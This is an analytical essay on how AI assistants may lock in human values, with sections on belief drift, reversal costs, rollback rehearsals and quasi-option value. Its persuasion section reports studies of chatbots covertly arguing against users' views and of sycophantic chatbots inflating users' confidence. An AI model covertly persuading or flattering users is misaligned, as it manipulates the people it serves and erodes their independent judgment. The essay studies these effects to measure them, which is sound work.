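At or below 1, the group settles on the right answer. Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 simulated runs at each of three values. At 0.9 the group approached the truth, at 1.0 it did so with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run ended on a false answer. At 1.1, confidence doubles about every 15 rounds, while evidence from people's own observations grows only linearly, so new observations soon make almost no difference and random errors from the first few rounds decide where the group ends up.

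For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot averaged everyone's beliefs, a would be 1/(N − 1), and the group would cross the threshold only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

Better record-keeping can also reduce double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language models trained to take account of where reports come from. In a test, each model received three rounds of repeated reports with no new evidence, then one new piece of evidence. The training reduced drift during the repeated rounds, and errors in responding to the new evidence, by 65% to 91% on average. The test does not show whether people can learn to do the same.

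The theorem applies only partly to values. It applies directly to factual beliefs that support moral views, such as the belief that joint custody harms children. But where a commitment has no true answer, people can't have settled on a wrong one, and families in A and D may not be estimating the same thing. The growth of confidence may still apply. If people take a view's popularity as a reason to hold it, and a chatbot keeps telling them how popular it is, they can become very sure of a view that became popular by chance. Researchers could test for this by starting several similar groups with the same chatbot and checking whether they end up firmly committed to different values.

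### Is there a best set of values to track?

The DeepMind model treats E as where people's values ought to go. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change. If E moves because a government is eroding human rights, an assistant may protect people by holding them to their old values. In the arbitration example, A's rules become more advantageous as more people adopt them, so D's families would count as badly adapted under the model for keeping their own.

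The remedy they simulate has the same problem. It weakens the assistant's pull when V is far from E, which worked well after a shock. But a real assistant could do this only if somebody told it where its user's values should be heading.

An evaluator can measure speed without knowing E, because r depends only on the learning rates and the strength of the pull. The evaluator can therefore time how quickly people's answers settle without judging whether the final answers are good.

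A shorter recovery time isn't always better, though, because people who believed whatever they heard last would adapt almost instantly. A useful measure would therefore time people's response to experience and argument separately from their response to pressure. Hewitt and colleagues use organised citizens' meetings as the standard for judging a chatbot's influence, so they don't have to assume a correct set of values. An evaluator could similarly ask whether people with assistants respond to a good argument as readily as people in such a meeting.

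### How strong is the pull in practice?

The default strength of 0.1 is an assumption, not an estimate from data. The experiment closest to everyday use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), suggests a weak influence. It gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

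The small figure reflects both how persuasive the chatbot was and how often the topic came up. An arbitration assistant would discuss family values far more often than a general chatbot discusses one economic policy.

Extrapolating from eight weeks to ten years is also hard. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on earlier experiments in which, a month after a persuasive conversation, about half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. If covert influence faded that fast, its total effect would never exceed about 0.05 standard deviations, but if it didn't fade at all, the effect would reach 2.2 in ten years.

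Open persuasion has much larger effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems moved opinion about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds little sign of such effects in real campaigns. When one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent chatbot messages to voters, only 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli argues that experiments guarantee persuaders attention they rarely get elsewhere. This argument is less reassuring about personal assistants, because their users already pay attention to them.

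These experiments tested whether AI can move people towards a new view, whereas α is a pull towards their old one. The evidence for such a pull is mixed. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots that argued against people's views made those people less confident for up to 21 days, but chatbots that argued in favour had no detectable effect, which counts against a strong pull. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when people were trying to discover a hidden rule, a flattering chatbot made them surer of their guesses and less likely to find it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to a less direct route, since people who turn away from friends and family also lose a source of new views.

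An assistant can also speed up adaptation. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations with AI about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, without any instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points. An AI that had to persuade without evidence was far less effective. In the model's terms, supplying facts raises w, the rate at which people learn about their circumstances.

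The lag depends on α/λ, so even a weak pull can produce a large lag if the assistant learns slowly. A pull of 0.01 doubles the lag if the assistant's learning rate is also 0.01. Current assistants seem slow to notice change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) tested 25 models on six-month histories of simulated users whose preferences had changed after events such as a promotion. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread, and the best model answered only 52.8% of all questions correctly. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the system best at tracking changed preferences still relied on an outdated one in 25.7% of cases. Both tests mostly concern everyday preferences, and assistants may be better or worse at noticing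 changes in moral views.

### What a deployer would log

A company that runs an assistant could estimate recovery time from its own users. Qiu and colleagues also argue that AI companies are well placed to run randomised trials of long-term effects. The company would need four kinds of record:

- the answers of a panel of users to the same questions about values, every few weeks
- the assistant's stored picture of each of those users, with dates, to show how far it trails their answers
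- the dates of outside events that might change people's values, such as a new law or an epidemic
- which users the company had randomly assigned to an assistant without long-term memory, as a comparison case

The panel could follow the design of a study by Li and colleagues. They asked 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks, and to rate six relevant preferences again before and after an event that each person had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events changed little, so a company would need a large panel or a shock that affected everyone.

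Suppose a new law lets grandparents apply for custody, and support for letting them do so eventually rises from 20% to 60%. If support reaches 40% after 8 months among families whose assistant has no memory, and after 12 months among families whose assistant has long-term memory, then memory has lengthened the recovery time by half. At month 8, support in the memory group would be about 35%. With 1,000 people in each group, the 5-point difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error, enough to detect in a single survey. This method would probably underestimate the effect of memory, because families in the two groups talk to each other, and slow adaptation in one group would slow the other.

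Answers that don't change are hard to interpret. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 judgements by 240 people who had received feedback, and found that their reported beliefs often stayed the same. Some of them may not have changed their minds, while others may have rounded their answers or moved a slider only after a large change in belief. The company could ask some questions twice within a few days to see how much answers vary by chance, and include practical choices, such as which custody rule a family would pick for a described case. It would also have to keep surveying the panel until opinions stopped changing, because it can't identify the half-way point of a change without knowing where the change ended.

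## Estimating whether the change can be undone, and at what cost

If families later wanted D's custody rule again, they would still have to restore it. The cost of undoing the merger is its *reversal cost*, which an assessor has to estimate before anyone has tried to undo it. Some evidence comes from the formal rules for changing an institution, the history of similar reversals, and practical tests of whether the old arrangement still works.

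### How hard an institution is to amend

Political scientists have long scored constitutions by how hard they are to amend. One 2004 index runs from 1 to 4 and adds a point for each of several hurdles, such as a referendum or a two-thirds majority in the legislature. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, adds up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must agree. In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, so the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. A second chamber adds to the score only to the extent that its party make-up differs from the first chamber's. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers, whose make-up differs by 0.281, so its score is 2/3 × 1.281, or about 0.85. Minor hurdles such as a quorum add 0.01 each. The 94 democracies in the study score between 0.5 and 1.51.

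If each of the four communities could change its own rulebook by a simple majority in its assembly, each rulebook would score 0.5. The merged rulebook would score 2.0 if changing it required a simple majority in all four assemblies, higher than any of the 94 democracies.

Scholars disagree about whether such scores predict anything. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) compared amendment rules with amendment rates across 790 past and present constitutions. None of its measures of the formal rules was statistically significant, and some had the opposite relationship to the one expected. The existing indices also agreed poorly with one another: only three pairs correlated above 0.5, and one pair correlated negatively.

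Ginsburg and Melton argue that a better predictor is *amendment culture*, people's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable at all, whatever the issue. Their example is the United Kingdom, where politics keeps the constitution stable without any special amendment rule. They measure amendment culture by the rate of amendment under a country's previous constitution, which can give odd results. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the previous constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so on this measure American amendment culture is fossilised.

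Tsebelis objects that a country's earlier amendment rate is just an earlier value of the outcome being explained, and that including it makes every other factor look weaker. Many of the 790 constitutions also belonged to dictatorships that could ignore them. Among democracies alone, Tsebelis finds that higher scores go with fewer amendments (p = 0.0003). Adding a referendum requirement lowers the rate from about one amendment every four years to one every eight.

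In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a later book chapter covering 103 democracies, Tsebelis argues that a high score makes amendments rare while a low score only permits them. He estimates that the expected number of amendments falls from 0.37 a year at a score of 0.5 to 0.07 at 1.5, with wide variation among low-scoring countries. His conclusion that the relationship is stronger for more important amendments is less convincing. The evidence that the average rate falls as scores rise is weaker for fundamental amendments than for all amendments. The stronger result comes from the spread of rates, which narrows as scores rise. Some narrowing is to be expected, because fundamental amendments happen only about once every 23 years on average and a rate can't go below zero.

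An index can also misrepresent how a rule works in practice. Tsebelis gives an election followed by a second parliamentary vote the same weight as a referendum. But Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, point out that amendments rarely matter in Greek general elections, where people vote for the party they prefer anyway, and that the main obstacle to amendment is distrust between the parties. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, compared amendment rates in 54 countries with survey-based scores for national culture. They found more amendments in individualistic societies and fewer in societies that dislike uncertainty.

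The merger's score of 2.0 is a clear warning, though a low score would not have been very reassuring. An assessor should also check how often the communities have revised their rulebooks. If D's assembly last changed a rule fifty years ago, it may never use its formal power to change the merged rules. Software adds a problem that constitutional scholars seldom have to consider, because the assemblies can vote to change the text of the rulebook but the operator controls what the AI system applies.

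Some rules are deliberately hard to reverse. Many constitutions make human rights difficult or impossible to amend so that a temporary majority can't remove them. The assessor estimates the cost of reversal, but whether that cost is too high depends on what it protects.

### How often people have reversed such changes

The best historical record of large political reversals comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores how democratic countries are. In V-Dem's *U-turns* (2025), Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg examine the substantial declines in democracy (*autocratisation*) that began in democratic countries between 1900 and 2023. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and then recovered, on average within five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more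 than a decade.

An assessor could take 46% as a starting estimate of the chance that people will reverse a harmful change, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, use a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. They require a fall of at least 0.10, followed by a rise of at least 0.10 that begins no more than five years after the fall ended. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary. Argentina's recovery in the early 1970s counts because the gap was exactly five years, but its return to democracy in 1983 doesn't because the gap was six. The 46% is therefore a rate of prompt reversal, and late reversals look rare partly because the definition excludes many of them.

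Unfinished episodes also make it hard to estimate how often a change is undone. Nord and colleagues also counted declines that began in autocracies, and found that 98 of 204 finished episodes (48%) ended in reversal. (The version published in 2025 has 102 of 198, or 52%.) The share rose from 42% before the mid-1990s to 70% (32 of 46) since. But another 40 episodes were still under way at the end of 2022, and episodes that people reverse quickly are the first to finish. If none of the 40 ended in reversal, the recent share would be 37%, below the earlier 42%.

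Other researchers are more pessimistic. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, find that only four of the 25 countries where democracy has eroded under elected governments since 1990 have reversed the decline. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, find that nearly 90% of the countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to hold their regained level for five years, partly because new governments had reasons to keep the powers their predecessors had taken. V-Dem estimates that democracy has returned after 54% of breakdowns in the last 30 years. If only a tenth of those recoveries lasted, about one breakdown in twenty would have led to a lasting recovery.

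Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, use V-Dem data for 202 countries and find that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition. These results therefore don't mean that autocracy is unusually stable. Assessors should state which definition of reversal their estimate uses, because someone who wanted a particular answer could find a respectable source for almost any base rate between 5% and 70%.

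All of these figures describe institutions that people ran. According to V-Dem, recoveries have mostly depended on independent courts, fair elections, united opposition parties and mass protest, usually within one electoral cycle. Much of this works because rulers need other people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. Even the worst regimes depended on people, which left those people with some influence. A strike by clerks and arbitrators could once have closed the four communities' courts, but it wouldn't stop an AI service that employs almost none.

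The arbitration service may also be easier to undo than a dictatorship, because it has no army and its contract may expire. The base rate is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Checking which mechanisms behind past recoveries would still work is more useful. For example, D's families may still have a court that can give the operator orders, but may no longer be able to withhold labour.

### Testing the way back

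A community can have the legal right to go back but lack the means. To restore D's rulebook, it would need the old software, usable case files, someone to take over the work, and arbitrators who know D's rules. An assessor can test each of these.

Archived software slowly stops working as the systems around it change. The surest way to keep the old service usable is to keep using it, for example by sending it 2% of new disputes. This costs a known amount of money each year, and it lets staff find faults while they are still small.

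Exported data may open in the old system but lack distinctions that system used. Suppose the merged service files all custody disputes under "care of children", while D's system had separate headings for custody by parents and by grandparents. D's system could open an exported file, but nobody could tell which heading it belonged under. The operator can check for this by converting 500 of D's old files into the merged format and back, then counting how many return to their original heading. It must do this before deleting the originals.

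A working substitute needs enough capacity as well as the right rules. If the AI service decides 2,000 disputes a month and the remaining human arbitrators can decide 300, a shutdown would add 1,700 disputes to the backlog every month. The assessor should ask how long the substitute would take to reach full capacity, and who would decide urgent custody cases in the meantime.

Skills are probably the hardest part to restore. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and makes them less able to manage when the systems fail. Kulveit and colleagues note that people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to do, so the loss can start before the AI system takes over. If 40 arbitrators know D's rules today, a tenth of those remaining retire each year, and nobody replaces them, about 14 will be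 left after ten years and about five after twenty. Long before the last one retires, there may be too few left to teach the rules to others.

Even when all the parts exist, they may not work together. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 59% chance of working. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. GitLab had several backup methods, but the regular backups did not work. The company recovered most of the data only because someone had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier.

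A rehearsal finds such faults in advance. The operator could return one district to D's rulebook for a week, then report how many hours the switch took, how many files went missing, and how often the rulings matched those that experienced D arbitrators would have given. Repeating the rehearsal matters because one success proves little. Even after ten successes in a row, the chance of failure could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A week's rehearsal also can't show whether the old service would keep working for a year, or whether the operator would cooperate if it didn't want to go back.

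Rehearsals also provide costs for work actually done, while a plan provides only an estimate, which is likely to be too low if the planner wants the merger to go ahead.

### What the cost consists of

Reversal cost has four main parts, and most budgets include only the first:

- **direct spending** on software, file conversion, offices and staff
- **coordination**, meaning the time and effort needed to get families, courts and other services to switch together
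- **lost skills**, which people have to relearn or work out again from old records
- **opposition** from those who gain from the arrangement and will spend money or influence to keep it

The following invented figures show how the cost of undoing the merger might grow.

| Part of the cost | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Coordination | 2 | 6 | 12 |
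| Lost skills | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Opposition | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 8 | 25 | 50 |

The total cost depends on who is trying to undo the merger. If all the opposition comes from the operator, the operator could reverse the merger after five years for 17, while D's families would have to pay the full 25. Part of the families' payment might be compensation to the operator. Economists would call that part a transfer and leave it out of the cost to society, but families who can't afford it would still be unable to undo the merger.

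Bianchi and colleagues' finding about new governments suggests that even a council elected to restore D's rulebook might oppose doing so once it controlled the merged service and its records. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in which companies that profit from AI use their economic power to influence policy, and the policy then increases that power.

### Why the cost usually grows

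The standard explanation of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) lists Arthur's reasons as learning effects, economies of scale and network externalities (the benefits each user gets from there being other users). Once enough people have adopted an inferior product, a newcomer is better off choosing it than a superior rival.

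A simplified version applies to the merger. Suppose there are 10,000 families, 1,000 of them in D, and the service introduces the merged rules district by district, starting with D's. Each D family values living under D's rules at 25. For every hundred families who share a rulebook, its worth to each family using it rises by 1, because more lawyers know it and there are more past rulings to rely on.

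| Families using the merged rules | Worth of staying | Worth of going back alone | Worth of going back with all 1,000 D families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 25 | 35 |

At 2,000 families, any D family that wants to leave can do so and be better off. At 3,000, every D family would gain if they all went back together, but none would gain by going first. This coordination problem is fairly cheap to overcome, because each family that leaves makes D's rules more attractive and the merged rules less so. Once 250 have left, the two sets of rules are worth the same and the rest have reason to follow without payment, so a subsidy for the first 250 families would be enough.

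At 6,000 families, there is no such tipping point, because even if all 1,000 went back together, each would be 25 worse off than before. Nobody's opinion of D's rules changes between the first row and the last, so a survey of families' values would not detect the growth in cost.

Hila extends Arthur's argument to the use of AI. In Hila's theoretical model, each person may have good reason to hand work to an AI system without checking the results, but when everyone does this, shared standards of evidence decline, and no individual can repair them alone. Families who stopped checking the arbitration service's reasoning would face the same problem, because one careful family can't keep a profession of independent reviewers in business.

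Reversal costs can also fall over time. Better AI might reconstruct D's rules cheaply from a few hundred surviving rulings, and software gets cheaper to rebuild. This would mostly reduce direct spending, with less effect on the costs of coordination and opposition, which together make up more than half of the total after ten years.

### Expressing lock-in as a price

Energy researchers can express part of this as a single number. In *Assessing carbon lock-in* (2015), Peter Erickson and colleagues studied equipment such as power stations and vehicles, which is expensive to build but often cheap to keep running. One of their measures is how high a carbon price (a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide) would have to be to make replacing the equipment early worthwhile. Worldwide, they found the greatest lock-in for coal power stations, gas power stations and oil-fuelled vehicles.

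The calculation is simple:

price needed = (full cost of the replacement − running cost of the existing equipment) / emissions avoided

Suppose, again with invented figures, that electricity from a new coal plant costs 70 per megawatt-hour, including 30 for building the plant, and that wind power costs 75. The coal plant emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Before anybody builds the plant, a carbon price of just over 5 per tonne makes wind cheaper. Afterwards, the 30 is already spent, so wind has to compete with a running cost of 40. Building the plant therefore raises the carbon price needed to make wind cheaper by 30, to just over 35.

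The same method applies to the merger if we calculate the subsidy per dispute that would make four rulebooks as cheap as one. If the merged service costs 20 per dispute and the four-rulebook service costs 26, a subsidy of 6 would preserve the four rulebooks today. If restoring them later would cost 50 per dispute, including new software and training, the subsidy would have to be 30. The merger would then have raised the cost of having four rulebooks by 24 per dispute.

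A price is useful because it can be compared between cases and rises smoothly where a yes-or-no test of reversibility would show no change. But this price measures only the financial obstacle. If the operator refuses to hand over the files, or nobody alive can interpret D's rules, no subsidy per dispute will restore those rules.

### Quasi-option value

Whether a reversal cost is too high to risk depends on the benefits of the merger and on what people might learn later. Economists worked out how to combine these for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that decision-makers who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Including quasi-option value, the extra value of being able to choose later with better information, corrects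 for this.

Suppose merging the rulebooks now yields an immediate gain of 10, and later either a further gain of 20, with probability 0.6, or a loss of 30, with probability 0.4. The loss might occur because the merged custody rules turn out to harm children whose parents have migrated for work. The expected later effect is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0, so merging now is worth 10 in total.

The communities could instead wait until they know which case they are in. They would give up the immediate 10, but they could then choose to merge only if merging is good.

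| Choice | Gain now | Later, if merging is good (0.6) | Later, if merging is bad (0.4) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now, permanently | 10 | 20 | −30 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the facts, then choose | 0 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then choose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because a later merger without new information would have an expected value of 0, the same as never merging. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which is 12 − 0 = 12.

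An assessor who ignored learning would compare 10 with 0 and merge. Subtracting the quasi-option value from the apparent advantage of merging corrects this and gives 10 − 12 = −2, so it is better to wait.

The 12 is a quasi-option value, which Michael Hanemann clarified in 1989 is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait. It is easy to misread as the amount by which waiting is better. The communities haven't decided, and without any prospect of learning they would merge and get 10. The prospect of learning raises the value of their best choice from 10 to 12, so that prospect is worth only 2 to them.

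#### When the merger can be undone

If the communities can undo the merger at a cost c, they no longer have to accept the loss of 30. When the news is bad, they pay c and avoid it. Merging now is then worth

10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × c = 22 − 0.4c

Merging is worth more than the 12 from waiting as long as c, the cost of undoing the merger, is below 25. If c is above 30, undoing the merger would cost more than living with it, so merging is worth 10 again.

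The relevant cost is that of undoing the change when the facts become known. In the invented cost table, undoing the merger after one year costs 8. If the facts are known by then, merging now is worth 18.8 and is clearly better than waiting. If they take five years, the cost is 25 and the two choices are equally good. After ten years the cost is 50, which is too high for anyone to choose to undo the merger. A rehearsed rollback can therefore justify a merger that would otherwise be too risky, if the communities learn about the merger's effects quickly.

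#### How good the evidence has to be

The result also depends on how reliable the evidence gained by waiting is. If it supports the right choice only 80% of the time, the communities will sometimes merge when they shouldn't or stay separate when they should merge. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 30 = 7.2, which is less than the 10 from a permanent merger now. Waiting is better only if the evidence is right more than about 92% of the time, which few studies of how a rulebook affects family life would achieve.

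A delay also matters if the communities value later gains less. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a gain of 12 in five years is worth about 9.9 today, just below 10. Economists routinely discount future gains and losses, but this is contentious when the people who would bear the loss haven't been born yet.

If nobody can tell how the merged rules work until some families have lived under them, waiting reveals nothing and has no quasi-option value. A trial in a tenth of the districts could provide the missing information. It would yield 1 at once and, if the results are good, another 20 once the other districts have merged. If the results are bad, the trial districts would lose 3 even if they couldn't go back. The expected value is 1 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 3 = 11.8, nearly as much as waiting for perfect information. But the trial districts bear the whole risk, so it matters who chooses them and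 whether they agree.

### Who would ask for the reversal

The calculation assumes that if the change turns out to be harmful, someone will notice, want to reverse it and have the power to do so. This assumption is least reliable for changes in values, because the action may remove the people who would object. Community D's share is forecast to fall to 1% with the merger, so by the time anyone knows that the merged custody rules do harm, there may be no one left who remembers an alternative.

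Giving reversal a probability accounts for part of this problem. Suppose undoing the merger would cost 20, which is below the limit of 25, so merging now looks better than waiting. If the chance that anyone acts on the bad news is only q, the expected loss in the bad case is 20q + 30(1 − q), and merging now is better only if q is above 0.5. At V-Dem's rate of 46%, merging would be worth 11.84, slightly less than waiting. That base rate is a poor guide to an arbitration service, but the example shows that a low reversal cost does not justify merging now if reversal is unlikely.

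A probability doesn't help if the merger changes what people count as a loss. Children who grow up under the merged rules might rate the bad outcome at −5 where their grandparents would have rated it at −30. Using the children's ratings, a permanent merger is worth 10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 20, twice as much as before, because the merger changed the values of the people judging it. An assessor can guard against this by also using the values people would have held without the merger, as in the comparison that scored each recommender system by three sets of preferences. If the sign of the answer depends on whose values the assessor uses, the calculation can't settle the decision.

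Adding everyone's gains and losses together also hides who gains and who loses. The 10 might go mostly to the operator and to families in A, while D's families bear most of the 30. The merger can then look worthwhile in total even though D's families would reject it for any compensation they were likely to receive. As with reachability, each group needs its own figure, based on the reversal cost it would face.

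The four assemblies could also shift the burden to those who want to keep the merger by adding a sunset clause, under which it would lapse after five years unless all four voted to renew it. D's assembly could then end the merger by withholding its own vote, instead of needing majorities in the other three as well. This would help people who are too few to win a campaign, but D would still need an assembly that represented them and a rulebook that its arbitrators could use.

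## Allowing for options nobody has thought of

A sunset clause can protect D's rulebook because everyone knows the rulebook exists. But the custody rule that families most want in fifty years may not be in any of the four rulebooks, and no measure described so far would reflect its loss. Each measure covers only a list that somebody has drawn up, such as the four value systems in the effective number or the six arrangements in the reachability table, and gives anything missing from that list a weight of zero.

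The missing entries can be the ones that matter most. Williams, in *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, notes that the Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, though they still owned slaves and crucified people. A Roman who listed the possible futures of Roman values would probably have left out a society without slaves. In a more recent example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. The decision-makers chose well, but climate change, one of the best reasons for their choice, played no part in their reasoning.

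Overlooking a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggest a way to tell the two apart. Telling a person that something "might or might not happen" can change their decision only if they hadn't already considered it.

An option missing from an assessor's list may be *unsampled*, meaning somebody already holds the value or follows the rule but the assessor hasn't come across it, or *uninvented*, meaning nobody has thought of it yet. Statisticians have good methods for estimating the number of unsampled options, but those methods don't work for uninvented ones.

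### Estimating what a survey missed

Suppose interviewers ask 200 people how arbitrators should settle custody disputes. They hear 30 distinct positions, of which 12 come from one person each and 6 from two people each.

The *Good–Turing estimator*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing, estimates the share of people who hold a position that nobody in the sample mentioned. It divides the number of positions heard exactly once by the number of interviews, which here gives 12/200, or 6%. This works because 12 of the 200 interviews contain a position missing from the other 199. The next person interviewed will be compared with 200 interviews instead of 199, so the chance that they hold a new position is about the same.

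A second formula, *Chao1*, estimates how many positions the interviewers missed. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains, estimators of this type compare how many types turned up once with how many turned up twice:

positions missed ≥ (heard once)² / (2 × heard twice) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

So at least about 42 positions exist. This is a minimum because the formula is exact only when all positions are equally common, and some are more common than others. If many positions came up once and few came up twice, most of the rare positions must be very rare, and the interviewers probably missed others like them. Chao1 therefore gives a better figure for the order 0 effective number than 30, the value it would otherwise have.

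Neither figure is precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good–Turing estimator's average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n, where n is the number of interviews. With 200 interviews, that worst case is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6% estimate. Reducing it to one point would take about 6,100 interviews. Even with a large sample, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor when the true share is tiny. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can avoid this without assumptions about how common the different types are.

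Careless coding does more damage. If 4 of the 12 positions heard once were really common positions that an interviewer had written down badly, the sample would contain 26 positions, and the Chao1 estimate would fall from 42 to about 31. Two people should therefore code the rare answers independently.

None of this helps with options nobody has thought of. The estimators only predict what further interviews would find among the same people with the same views, so they can't count a position that nobody holds. If interviewers had questioned every adult in Europe in 1800, the share of people holding a position the interviewers hadn't heard would have been zero, but nobody would have told them that emitting carbon dioxide was wrong.

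### What a taste for larger menus reveals

Economists have tried to infer the worth of unforeseen possibilities from people's choices. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later. Dekel and colleagues use the example of choosing a restaurant menu months before the dinner. People who know exactly what they will want gain nothing from a longer menu, so people who prefer one must be uncertain about their future tastes. Kreps shows that such preferences fit a simple formula:

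value of a menu = Σₛ max U(b, s)

Here s is a possible future taste, b is an option on the menu, and U(b, s) is how much the person would value that option if they had that taste. The formula takes the value of the best option for each taste and adds up these values.

Suppose a family might come to care most about either grandparents or quick rulings. If it cares most about grandparents, D's rules would be worth 5 and A's 2. If it cares most about quick rulings, D's would be worth 1 and A's 4. Adding the values from both cases, a menu with only D's rules is worth 5 + 1 = 6, and a menu with only A's is worth 2 + 4 = 6. A menu with both is worth 5 + 4 = 9, because the family could choose the better rulebook in each case. The extra 3 is the value of flexibility. An assessor could estimate it by asking what the family would pay to keep both rulebooks, and the family wouldn't have to say what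 might change its mind.

Such answers are hard to interpret, because different sets of imagined futures can produce the same preferences. Dekel and colleagues describe someone choosing between menus of up to three dishes who always prefers the longer menu. This person might foresee three tastes that each favour one dish and are indifferent between the other two, or three tastes that each rank all the dishes. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), the same three economists solve this by letting menus include lotteries, such as a 50% chance of each of two dishes. The choices then reveal a single set of future tastes, and the size of that set measures how uncertain the person is about them. But few families could say how much they value a menu that includes a 50% chance of D's rulebook.

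People may also want fewer options because of temptation or regret, and *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) cites work on both. Divorced parents, for example, might well prefer a service that can't reopen their custody ruling. Their answers would then understate how uncertain they are about the future.

The method's main limitation for measuring foreclosure is that a menu can contain only existing options. The method can show that people want to keep D's rulebook for reasons they can't yet name, but it can't assign a value to a rulebook that nobody has written. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) questions whether the approach represents ignorance at all, since it treats people as if they knew every way they might later value the options. Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic on this point.

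Later choices can show what people overlooked. *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) identifies when a person's choice of menu, together with their later choice from it, reveals tastes they had failed to anticipate. If no family would pay to keep community C's rulebook, but 8% of families ask for it five years later, the assessor knows that willingness to pay understated the value of keeping it.

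### Updating after a discovery

When somebody does think of a new arrangement, forecasters have to fit it into their existing probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep the same relative probabilities. Suppose forecasters give A's rules a 50% chance of being in force in twenty years, a negotiated rulebook 30%, and free choice among rulebooks 20%. Then somebody proposes that panels of relatives decide custody, and they give this a 10% chance. The other chances then fall to 45%, 27% and 18%. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to sampling, where an interviewer who hears a new position would keep the relative likelihoods of the positions heard before.

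Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because a discovery can affect some of the old possibilities more than others. For example, panels of relatives might work best when each family can choose its own rulebook, in which case thinking of them would make free choice more likely relative to A's rules. They conclude that there is no general rule for revising beliefs after such a discovery. That seems right, although keeping the ratios is a sensible starting point when the new idea has no obvious connection to the old ones.

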